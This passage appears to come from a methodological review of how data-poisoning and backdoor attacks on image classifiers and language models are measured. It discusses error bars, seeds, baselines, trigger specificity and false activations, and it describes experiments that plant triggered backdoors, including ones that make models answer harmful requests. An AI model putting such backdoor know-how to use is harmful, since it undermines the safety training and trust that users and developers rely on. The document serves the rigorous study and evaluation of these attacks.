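| Poisoned images | Patch, one label: random → selected | Patch, shifted labels: random → selected | SIG: random → selected |
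|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.9% → 0.8% | 0.7% → 0.7% | 3.5% → 11.4% |
| 108 | 62.6% → 76.4% | 0.9% → 36.6% | 12.0% → 32.7% |
| 216 | 81.7% → 85.8% | 39.9% → 67.0% | 18.7% → 51.3% |
| 432 | 89.2% → 91.6% | – | 36.5% → 65.8% |

Selecting which images to poison helped most when randomly chosen images worked only some of the time. With 27 images, the two patch attacks failed whether the images were selected or random, and with 432, the one-label attack was already near its maximum success rate with random images. For SIG, 216 selected images worked better than 432 random ones, so a poison count measured with random images can overstate how many a careful attacker needs.

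An attacker can also generate images instead of selecting existing ones. Souri and colleagues used an image generator to produce images that people still recognised as the poison class but that shared features, such as colours, with the target. They altered these images with gradient matching and kept the most promising ones. With 50 poisoned images, the success rate rose from 20% for ordinary gradient matching to 70%. This gain reflects both the generated images and the final selection, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

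Both methods require knowledge of the training data. Zhu and colleagues selected from the whole training set, and Souri and colleagues needed all or much of it to train their image generator. Random selection is a better model of an attacker who can't see the rest of the data.

### Shared lists of trials

Choosing targets at random can make two equally strong attacks look different. Suppose half of all targets are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with 30%. If one team draws 12 easy targets out of 20 and another draws 8, their expected success rates are 66% and 54%.

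Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the random seed that assigns targets and poison images, so every attack is tested on the same ones. Geiping and colleagues used 20 fixed trials and published their seeds. Souri and colleagues averaged over 10 randomly chosen pairs of target and poison class, so a single unusual pair could move the result by up to 10 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a single trial out of 20.

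Even a study with a shared list of targets can make exceptions. For MetaPoison, Geiping and colleagues downloaded ready-made poison meant to make a model label ten bird images "dog". They report its 69.5% success rate beside those of attacks on random pairs, although they note that attacks generally work better between related classes. Developers can also tune an attack to the targets on a public list. Testing the finished attack on a fresh random draw of targets would reveal this.

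Results for each target are useful alongside the average, but for triggerless attacks they require training several models per target. With computing power for 160 runs, a team could attack 160 targets once each or 20 targets eight times each. The first design gives a better estimate of the average, and the second shows which targets are hard to attack.

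## Seeds, number of trials and error bars

Two training runs with the same target, trigger and poison count can give very different results. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent backdoor had success rates from 23% to 99.7% in four runs that differed only in their seed. A success rate therefore needs an error bar, whose size depends on what the experimenters varied between repetitions.

### Where the variation comes from

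Results can change with the model's initial weights, the order of the training data, the choice and placement of the poisoned examples, the target or trigger, the test prompts and the random sampling of a language model's output. Most ways of repeating an experiment vary only some of these.

| What the experimenter repeats | Variation it captures | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to one prompt | Sampled outputs | Prompt, model, poison, target |
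| Tests on new prompts | Prompts and sampled outputs | Model, poison, target |
| Training with a new seed and the same poison | Initial weights and data order | Poison, target |
| Drawing new poison with the same training seed | Choice and placement of poison | Initial weights, target |
| The full trial | All of these and the target | Attack method, training settings |

A single seed often controls several sources of randomness at once. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, one seed determined the choice of poisoned examples, the initial weights of the added parameters and the order of the data. With 22 poisoned examples, success averaged 69% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The paper attributes this spread to some examples making better poison than others. That may be right, but the initial weights and data order changed too, so these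 runs can't show which source mattered.

*Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of backdoors in models trained on DNA sequences, takes the opposite approach. All training runs of one model, Evo 2, share a seed for the initial weights and data order, and a separate seed determines where the poison goes. Any difference between a poisoned model and its matched clean model must then come from the poison. But results from one training seed can't show whether the attack would work equally well with another.

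The effect of the seed also depends on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large without any poison, using five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.07 points on one task and 18 points on another.

Individual predictions can also change between seeds even when average accuracy is steady. On a task about word meanings, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 2.8 points, but two models with different seeds disagreed on about 21% of the test items. This matters for triggerless attacks, which aim at a single input. Clean models with the same accuracy may label that input differently, so it takes more than one clean model to measure how often the input gets the attacker's label without poison.

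### The standard error of a success rate

If an attack succeeds in a share p of N independent trials, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error is largest when p = 0.5. With 10 trials, it is then √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points. It falls to 10 points with 25 trials and 5 points with 100, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. The table applies the formula to some published experiments on image classifiers.

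| Trials | Standard error at 50% success | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | Original hidden-trigger backdoor, random class pairs |
| 20 | 11.2 points | Geiping and colleagues |
| 25 | 10.0 points | Schwarzschild and colleagues, TinyImageNet models trained from scratch |
| 30 | 9.1 points | Original feature collision |
| 50 | 7.1 points | Original convex polytope |
| 100 | 5.0 points | Schwarzschild and colleagues, most experiments |

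The experiments differ in their use of pretrained models as well as in their number of trials. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original feature collision and convex polytope experiments used the same pretrained models in every trial, so their results contain no variation between pretrained models. Schwarzschild and colleagues improved on this by drawing one of ten pretrained models for each trial. However, their 100 trials still share ten models, and the formula treats the trials as fully independent.

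Readers also need to check what an error bar represents. Schwarzschild and colleagues report one standard error on each side, as in 92% ± 2.7 points for feature collision. Such a range contains the true rate only about two-thirds of the time. A *95% confidence interval* comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For 92 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 85% to 96%.

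The difference between two attacks' success rates includes the error in both rates. If each attack succeeds in about half of 100 trials, each rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. Testing both attacks on the same targets can reduce this, because targets that are easy for one attack tend to be easy for the other. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 points.

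### When every trial gives the same result

The formula fails when an attack succeeds in every trial or in none, because it gives a standard error of zero at p = 0 or p = 1, even after only a few trials.

Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this by setting p to 0.5 in the formula whenever there are fewer than five successes or five failures. They therefore report a perfect score in 100 trials as 100% ± 5 points. Geiping and colleagues report 100% ± 5.59 points when all 20 trials succeed and call this a worst-case estimate, but the largest possible standard error with 20 trials is 11.2 points, twice as large.

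Wilson's interval is a better choice near 0% and 100%. Its limits are

[ p + z²/(2N) ± z√( p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/N),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If all N trials succeed, the lower limit simplifies to N/(N + 3.84), and the upper limit is 100%. Twenty successes in 20 trials therefore give an interval from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of confidence interval on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true success rates. With 100 results per set, the usual "95%" interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval did well even with small samples. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than it needs to be.

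Sometimes only one limit matters, such as the highest true rate that could plausibly produce no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If an attack fails in all 100 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 3.0%. An attack that works on one model in 50 could plausibly fail 100 times in a row. If an attack succeeds in all N trials, the corresponding lower limit is 0.05^(1/N).

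| Trials | Highest plausible rate if all fail | Lowest plausible rate if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

An attack that succeeds with all three seeds tested may still fail more often than it works. Showing that it succeeds at least 90% of the time would take 29 successes in a row.

Of the 72 models in the 250-document experiments, 24 had 250 poisoned documents in their training data. If the attack succeeded on all 24, the lowest plausible success rate would be 88%. However, pooling the models assumes that the attack is equally reliable at every model size, which is close to what the experiment was meant to test. An estimate for the 13-billion-parameter model alone would be based on only three runs.

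Counting successes also throws away information. With 250 documents, the average rise in perplexity that Souly and colleagues measured was well above their threshold for success. If repeated runs all score that high, a failure in the next run is less likely than we would estimate from the count of three successes alone. This argument doesn't hold if a small share of runs fail completely, because a sample of three could easily include none of them.

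### Three hundred prompts on three models

Testing three poisoned models on 300 prompts each produces 900 results, but these are not independent trials, because all the results from one model share its initial weights, data order and poison. If a model happened to learn the backdoor badly, all 300 of its results will tend to be low.

Suppose the three models have success rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, for an average of 70%. Treating the results as 900 independent trials gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/900), or 1.5 points. But the models' success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error of their average is 20/√3, or 11.5 points. With only three models, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of about 2, so it runs from 20% to beyond 100%.

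Prompts vary as well, since some trigger the backdoor more easily than others. If m models all answer the same q prompts, the standard error of the average is

√( V_model/m + V_prompt/q + V_rest/(mq) ),

where V_model is the variance between models, V_prompt is the variance between prompts and V_rest is everything else, including random sampling of outputs. For a true success rate of 70%, the three variances must add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table assumes that they are 0.04, 0.0625 and 0.1075.

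| Models | Prompts | Results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 11.7 points |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 11.6 points |
| 12 | 75 | 900 | 6.5 points |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 5.9 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while spreading the same 900 results over more models cuts it almost in half. Papers tend to use many prompts but few models, probably because running more prompts takes much less compute than training more models.

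An attack's success rate can vary widely between types of network. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on one type, 25% on another and 8% on a third. They report the average as 26% ± 4.4 points, but that error bar is for the average of these three types. As an estimate of the average over other types, 26% has a standard error of about 11 points, judging by the spread between the three.

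Another test used each set of poisoned images against two types of network. The success rate for bullseye polytope was 8.5%, with a standard error of 1.97 points, which matches the formula with N = 200. But if a set that works on one network tends to work on the other, the 200 trials are not independent and the standard error should be larger. If the two results always agreed, N would effectively be 100 and the standard error would be 2.8 points.

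#### Methods from language model evaluation

Researchers who evaluate ordinary language models face the same problem when a test has several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for related results within a group. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. Most published evaluations still have no error bars. *evalci* (2026) provides these methods in a software library to make them easier to use.

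In a poisoning experiment, each trained model is a cluster. Miller's formula would give about 9.4 points for the three models above, which is much closer to 11.5 than the naive 1.5 is, but still too low. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are unreliable when there is little data. They recommend a statistical model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution whose spread is estimated from the results.

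When a study samples several responses to each prompt, Miller recommends averaging the responses to each prompt first and then calculating the standard error across prompts. Hu and colleagues used 995 prompts, with 32 responses each. If the prompts' success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, pooling all the responses would give a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, while averaging by prompt would give 0.94. Neither figure includes variation between trained models.

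Extra responses per prompt also have a limited effect, because they don't reduce the differences between prompts. In the same example, taking two responses per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, taking four reduces it by half, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

### What ranges and medians hide

Souly and colleagues show the lowest and highest values from their three pretraining seeds as a shaded band. The band accurately summarizes those runs, but it is not a 95% interval. If runs are independent and come from the same distribution, a new run will fall outside the range of the previous N with probability 2/(N + 1), so a fourth run has a 50% chance of falling outside the band.

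The Llama fine-tuning results are medians of five runs. One unusual run has little effect on a median, which is useful when that run reflects a technical fault. But a median can also hide occasional failures, which may be what an attacker or defender wants to know about.

The median is most misleading when each run either fully succeeds or fully fails. Results of 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 100% have a median of 100%, even though the attack failed in two of the five runs. If one of the three successful runs had failed, the median would have been 0%.

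| True share of runs that succeed | Average success rate expected | Chance that the median of five is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |

The median can jump suddenly as the poison count rises, even when the share of successful runs increases gradually. Souly and colleagues also plot the individual runs, so readers can check for this.

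In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found such a split in ordinary training. They reset the last layers of a small language model and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, the models formed two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. In separate experiments on addition, the most common result jumped as models grew, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

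These experiments involved no poison, but backdoors can show a similar pattern. When *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* repeated its attack on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, three seeds with 25 poisoned examples gave success rates of about 97%, 90% and 30%. The median is 90% and the average is 72%. With so few runs, listing all the results is clearer than reporting either one.

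Runs can also partly succeed. In the main experiment with 22 poisoned examples, the success rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. If every run had either fully succeeded or fully failed, the standard deviation would have been roughly 50 points, so some of those backdoors must have worked only part of the time.

### Uncertainty in the smallest sufficient poison count

Researchers estimate the minimum poison count from a curve of attack success rate against the number of poisons, k, so errors in the success rates carry over to the estimate. The spacing between the tested values of k adds uncertainty.

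In the first sweep of the LoRA experiments, which used one seed, the success rate was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25, which looked like a sudden jump. A second sweep tested every count from 15 to 24 with three seeds each, and the success rate rose more gradually.

| Poisoned examples | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
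| Average success | 31% | 31% | 39% | 46% | 56% | 73% | 79% | 69% | 92% | 94% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 9 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 17 | 16 | 22 | 2 | 6 |

The reported minimum of 23 examples is the first count at which average success passed 90%, so it depends heavily on a few runs near the threshold. The drop in success from 79% at 21 examples to 69% at 22 is probably chance, and a similar swing upwards at 22 would have lowered the minimum to 22.

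A straight line fitted to the logits of the ten averages uses all 30 runs. It reaches 90% success at 23.4 poisoned examples (95% interval roughly 22 to 25) and 50% at about 18 (17 to 19). The intervals are fairly narrow because the experiment tested many counts within the range where success was rising.

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment, three failures with 100 documents are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with 250 are consistent with one as low as 37%. If we count only successes and failures, the threshold for any one model size is therefore even less certain than the gap between 100 and 250 documents suggests. The overall finding is much stronger because the results were consistent across configurations and the rises in perplexity were large.

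In the German fine-tuning task on GPT-3.5, most settings were run once or twice. The two smaller datasets had a third run at some counts between 30 and 60 poisoned examples, where results varied most. Adding runs there is sensible when the number of runs is limited, since runs at counts where the attack almost always fails or almost always succeeds reveal little about the threshold. But the paper gives no interval for the counts at which success passed 80%, or for the curves fitted to the results.

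The *bootstrap* is one way to calculate an interval. The researcher draws runs at random from the original results, with replacement, refits the curve and records where it crosses the chosen success rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossing points form the interval. Each draw should take a whole trained model with all its test results, because drawing prompts separately would leave out the variation between models. With only a few models, the interval will probably still be too narrow, since Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small samples.

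An interval applies only to the experiment that produced it. The LoRA interval of 22 to 25 covers variation between seeds, but other choices affected success much more. With 25 poisoned examples, average success was 100% in the main set-up, 79% with a different trigger phrase and 53% with half as many trainable LoRA parameters.

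## Clean accuracy and behaviour without the trigger

An attack success rate covers only the inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The attacker also needs the model to behave normally on all other inputs, because a developer who notices a damaged model will probably not release it. Chen and colleagues therefore aimed to keep their poisoned face recognition models above 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Geiping and colleagues point out that a developer can measure the damage from an availability attack and change the training to reduce it, but has "no real way of noticing" a backdoor or a targeted triggerless attack.

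Many studies still neglect how a poisoned model behaves without the trigger. *ELBA-Bench* (2025), a set of backdoor tests for language models, was a response to earlier benchmarks that focused on attack success and overlooked performance on clean inputs.

### Two meanings of clean accuracy

Clean accuracy, as used for classifiers, requires a correct label for every test input. Most language model tasks have no single correct label, so Fendley and colleagues propose a broader "clean performance metric", the average score on clean test data by whatever measure suits the task. Researchers have used perplexity, the overlap between a summary and a reference text, and shifts in political bias. Fendley and colleagues also allow several measures at once, since one may stay steady while another changes.

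Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" more narrowly, to mean the share of trigger-free outputs that do not show the planted behaviour. For their German backdoor, it is the share of ordinary continuations that stay in English. For their harmful-request backdoor, it is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model refuses.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that continued every English text with the same English word would be useless, but its clean accuracy on the German test would be 100%. Conversely, a multiple-choice science test would not reveal that a model had started answering harmful requests.

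### What an average can hide

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a triggerless attack that makes the model misclassify one of them lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. At a true accuracy of 92%, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is 0.27 points. Geiping and colleagues' results for the bullseye polytope attack show that accuracy reveals little about such an attack.

| Training | Attack success | Accuracy |
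|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 91.97% |
| Very slight noise added to each update | 100% | 92.72% |
| Suspicious training images removed | 0% | 92.09% |

The attack worked every time on the models with the highest accuracy and never on models that scored slightly lower.

An average can also hide damage to a small group of inputs. Chen and colleagues tested their models on ten photographs of each of 1,283 people, so a model that stopped recognising one person altogether would lose at most 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. Their clean model scored 97.83%, and ten models, each trained with five poisoned images, scored between 97.50% and 97.85%. The largest drop, 0.33 points, could come from about 42 extra mistakes scattered across many people or from a complete failure to recognise four people. Measuring accuracy for each person would distinguish the two, and the person the attacker wants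 to impersonate is an obvious one to check.

Clean accuracy is more informative when the poison does broad damage. Chen and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into 1,154 face photographs and gave them all the same wrong name. Accuracy fell to 95.59% when the picture made up 2% of the blend, but only to 97.22% when it made up 5%. At 2%, the poisoned images were almost ordinary faces with wrong labels, which probably made it harder for the model to learn the trigger without learning the mistakes.

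### Choosing the baseline

A clean score means little without another model's score to compare it with, and the choice of that model can reverse the conclusion. Souly and colleagues randomly selected one Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It gave harmful answers to 96% of triggered requests and had a clean accuracy of 100%. They compared it with the original Llama and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples.

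| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless prompts that sound harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On ARC-Easy, the poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original model but 25 points higher than the clean fine-tuned one. The second comparison is closer to the effect of the poison, because both models were fine-tuned. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop from the original model to the format of the training data, which contained only free-form answers. After fine-tuning, the models often failed to give the letter of their chosen answer, which the scoring relied on. Souly and colleagues suggest that the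 poisoned model kept more of its abilities than the clean fine-tuned one because its training data were more varied.

However, the clean model may not be a perfect match, because Souly and colleagues do not say whether its training set kept the 100 refusals that accompanied the poison. If it didn't, the clean and poisoned training sets differed in 200 examples, only half of which were poison. A stricter control would keep those refusals and answer the 100 triggered requests with refusals too, so that only the harmful answers differed.

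Each score also comes from one model and 100 questions. If we treat the two fine-tuned models' answers as independent, the 95% interval for the 25-point gain on ARC-Easy runs from about 12 to 38 points. The intervals for the other three differences include zero. None of the four intervals accounts for variation between training runs, so retraining both models with different seeds could give a different result even on ARC-Easy.

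The rise in refusals from 6% to 29% happened without any poison and is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. The further 10-point rise in the poisoned model could be chance. The poisoned model refused 39% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, even though its clean accuracy was 100%. Clean accuracy in this experiment counts only refusals of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also score 100%.

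#### A closer match

Souly and colleagues' benchmark results for Pythia look very different. They tested the model that had received five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then 995 clean ones, which completed the original training schedule. The fully trained original Pythia model is therefore a close match for the one they tested.

| Benchmark | Original Pythia | Poisoned Pythia | Difference in points |
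|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |
| LAMBADA | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 |

No difference exceeds one point. The largest is on LogiQA, where Souly and colleagues' score for the original model differs from the published score by 1.5 points. LogiQA is also a poor test for damage here, because both models score no better than guessing among its four options.

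The poisoned Pythia was very similar to its baseline because their training differed in only five batches, and the rest was ordinary pretraining text. Fine-tuning changed how Llama answered questions in general, so the choice of baseline mattered much more for Llama.

#### A benchmark for twelve models

*PoisonForge* reports attack success, *spillover* and general ability for 12 language models. Spillover is the share of outputs on other tasks that contain the planted word. To measure general ability, the researchers compared each poisoned model with the original on three standard tests. The average change, ignoring direction, was 1.0 point, and the largest was 3.4 points.

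Reporting only the size of each change would hide that most of the poisoned models improved on ARC-Challenge and got worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, nine of the 12 poisoned models scored higher than the originals, and the average change across all 12 was +0.9 points. On MMLU, nine scored lower, and the average change was −0.4 points. Both shifts could come from the 1,000 clean fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning models on those examples alone would show how much of each change came from the poison.

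These tests also covered only one type of poison, which made models mention the year 1997. Scores on the standard tests stayed close to the originals regardless of how often the attack worked. This was true both when training changed only a small set of added parameters (43.1% average attack success) and when it changed all of the model's parameters (4.7%).

### Wrong triggers

A backdoor's *specificity* is how narrowly it responds to its intended trigger. Chen and colleagues tested it with a "wrong key", such as a different pair of glasses, and measured how often the model identified the wearer as the attacker's chosen person. The rate was 0% for every attack they tried.

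Even with such a result, the wrong glasses may still have caused errors. The test counted only cases where the model output the attacker's target, and with 1,283 possible names, a model that misidentified people wearing glasses would rarely output that name by chance. Testing whether the model still recognised the wearer would catch the other errors.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found much poorer specificity. When a bandana was the trigger, more than half of the 26 accessories tested set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. When sunglasses were the trigger, only one of 15 new pairs ever set it off, but three of the ten people in the clean training data wore eyeglasses. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

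The model had evidently learned from the clean photographs of people in eyeglasses that eyewear alone did not indicate the target. Chen and colleagues' much larger collection probably also included many people in glasses, which may explain their 0% result. Specificity therefore depends on the clean data as well as the trigger.

#### Why near-trigger accuracy can fall alone

Near-trigger accuracy is the equivalent measure for Souly and colleagues' language models. Their Llama model had a clean accuracy of 100% but a near-trigger accuracy of 93%, so it gave harmful answers to about 7% of harmful requests that contained a similar but wrong trigger.

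When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on fully poisoned batches, near-trigger accuracy dropped and then recovered, while clean accuracy did not change.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the backdoor fires when b × s is greater than 1, where b is the strength of the planted behaviour and s is the input's similarity to the trigger. Let s be 1 for the exact trigger, 0.6 for a similar one and 0.1 for ordinary text.

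| Stage | b | Exact trigger | Similar trigger | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in poisoning | 1.2 | Fires | Normal | Normal |
| End of poisoning | 2.0 | Fires | Fires | Normal |
| After clean training | 1.5 | Fires | Normal | Normal |

Ordinary text is so unlike the trigger that clean accuracy stays at 100% throughout. Clean training weakens the behaviour, stopping false activations before it stops the backdoor itself. Real prompts vary in how easily they set off a backdoor, so actual success rates change more gradually than in this model.

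When Souly and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned texts during training, near-trigger accuracy stayed high from the start, so fully poisoned batches may be an unusually hard test of specificity. Near-trigger accuracy also recovers during clean training, so poison placed earlier in pretraining can leave a backdoor that is harder to discover, though the attack becomes weaker.

#### How similar is "near"?

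A near-trigger score depends on which wrong triggers the researchers try. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tried substitute trigger words in several attacks on language models, and the substitutes also produced harmful responses. Moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. Testing a clean model on the same prompts would show whether the substitutes activated the backdoor or would have got past the model's safety training anyway.

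The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, has terms for these cases. *Robust inputs* contain a slightly altered trigger that still works. *Side-effect inputs* contain no trigger, but the poisoned model's output differs from the clean model's.

Some tolerance for variation in the trigger helps the attacker. Chen and colleagues' backdoors sometimes worked on photographs taken from such an extreme angle that only the side of the glasses was visible, where a backdoor that required an exact match would fail. But a backdoor that responds to too many variations is more likely to be discovered by accident.

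### False activation on ordinary inputs

Near-trigger tests use inputs chosen to resemble the trigger, so they don't measure how often a backdoor fires in normal use. For example, if the trigger is a long sentence, a common phrase from it might be enough to activate the backdoor.

*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) reports each attack's success rate on harmful requests with and without the trigger. This makes false activations easy to spot, but a matched clean model still needs the same test, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

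In *PoisonForge*, the original models never produced the planted words on the other tasks. After poisoning, average spillover was 0.47%, but two models averaged more than 1.3%, and the highest rate for a single attack was 6.6%. The test used ten prompts from each of 50 tasks, so if the planted word appeared in every answer to one task and nowhere else, spillover would be only 2%. Results for each task would therefore be useful, especially for tasks that resemble the attacker's target.

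Small tests can easily miss rare activations. A backdoor that fired on one ordinary prompt in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of never firing in a test of 500 prompts. It would fire about 1,000 times a day in a service that handled a million similar prompts daily.

### What a useful report contains

The most important comparison is with a matched clean model, or ideally several trained from different seeds. The original model is a useful second baseline because it shows how much fine-tuning changed the model overall.

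Researchers should also compare the two models question by question. Suppose a clean model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and a poisoned one answers 790 correctly. If the poisoned model misses 30 questions that the clean model got right, and gets 20 right that the clean model missed, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −2.4 to +0.4 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a much wider interval, from −4.5 to +2.5 points.

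The paired interval suggests that any loss on this kind of question is probably below 2.4 points, which is more precise than "no significant difference". The 50 changed answers may also reveal damage to a particular topic. The right comparison for that count is the number of changes between two clean models, because clean models with different seeds also disagree, on about a fifth of the items in one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks.

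No single set of ordinary inputs can reveal every kind of side effect.

| Input without the trigger | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark questions | Loss of general ability |
| Ordinary text, scored by perplexity | Damage too small to change the answers, as in the power-law experiments above |
| Tasks similar to the poisoned one | Planted behaviour that has spread |
| Harmful requests | Weakened refusals |
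| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Excessive refusals |
| Similar but wrong triggers | Poor specificity |

All of these scores should come from the same checkpoint as the attack success rate. Souly and colleagues ran the Pythia benchmarks after 995 clean batches, by which time attack success had declined and near-trigger accuracy had recovered. Those results should be reported alongside the lower success rate, not the high one measured right after poisoning.

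The two benchmark tables also cover only one Pythia model and one Llama model, not the 72 models in the gibberish experiments. For those 72, Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised perplexity within each model. That measure would not detect damage that raised perplexity equally with and without the trigger. Comparing the poisoned models with matched clean models on the same ordinary passages would show whether 250 poisoned documents affected the models' general quality.
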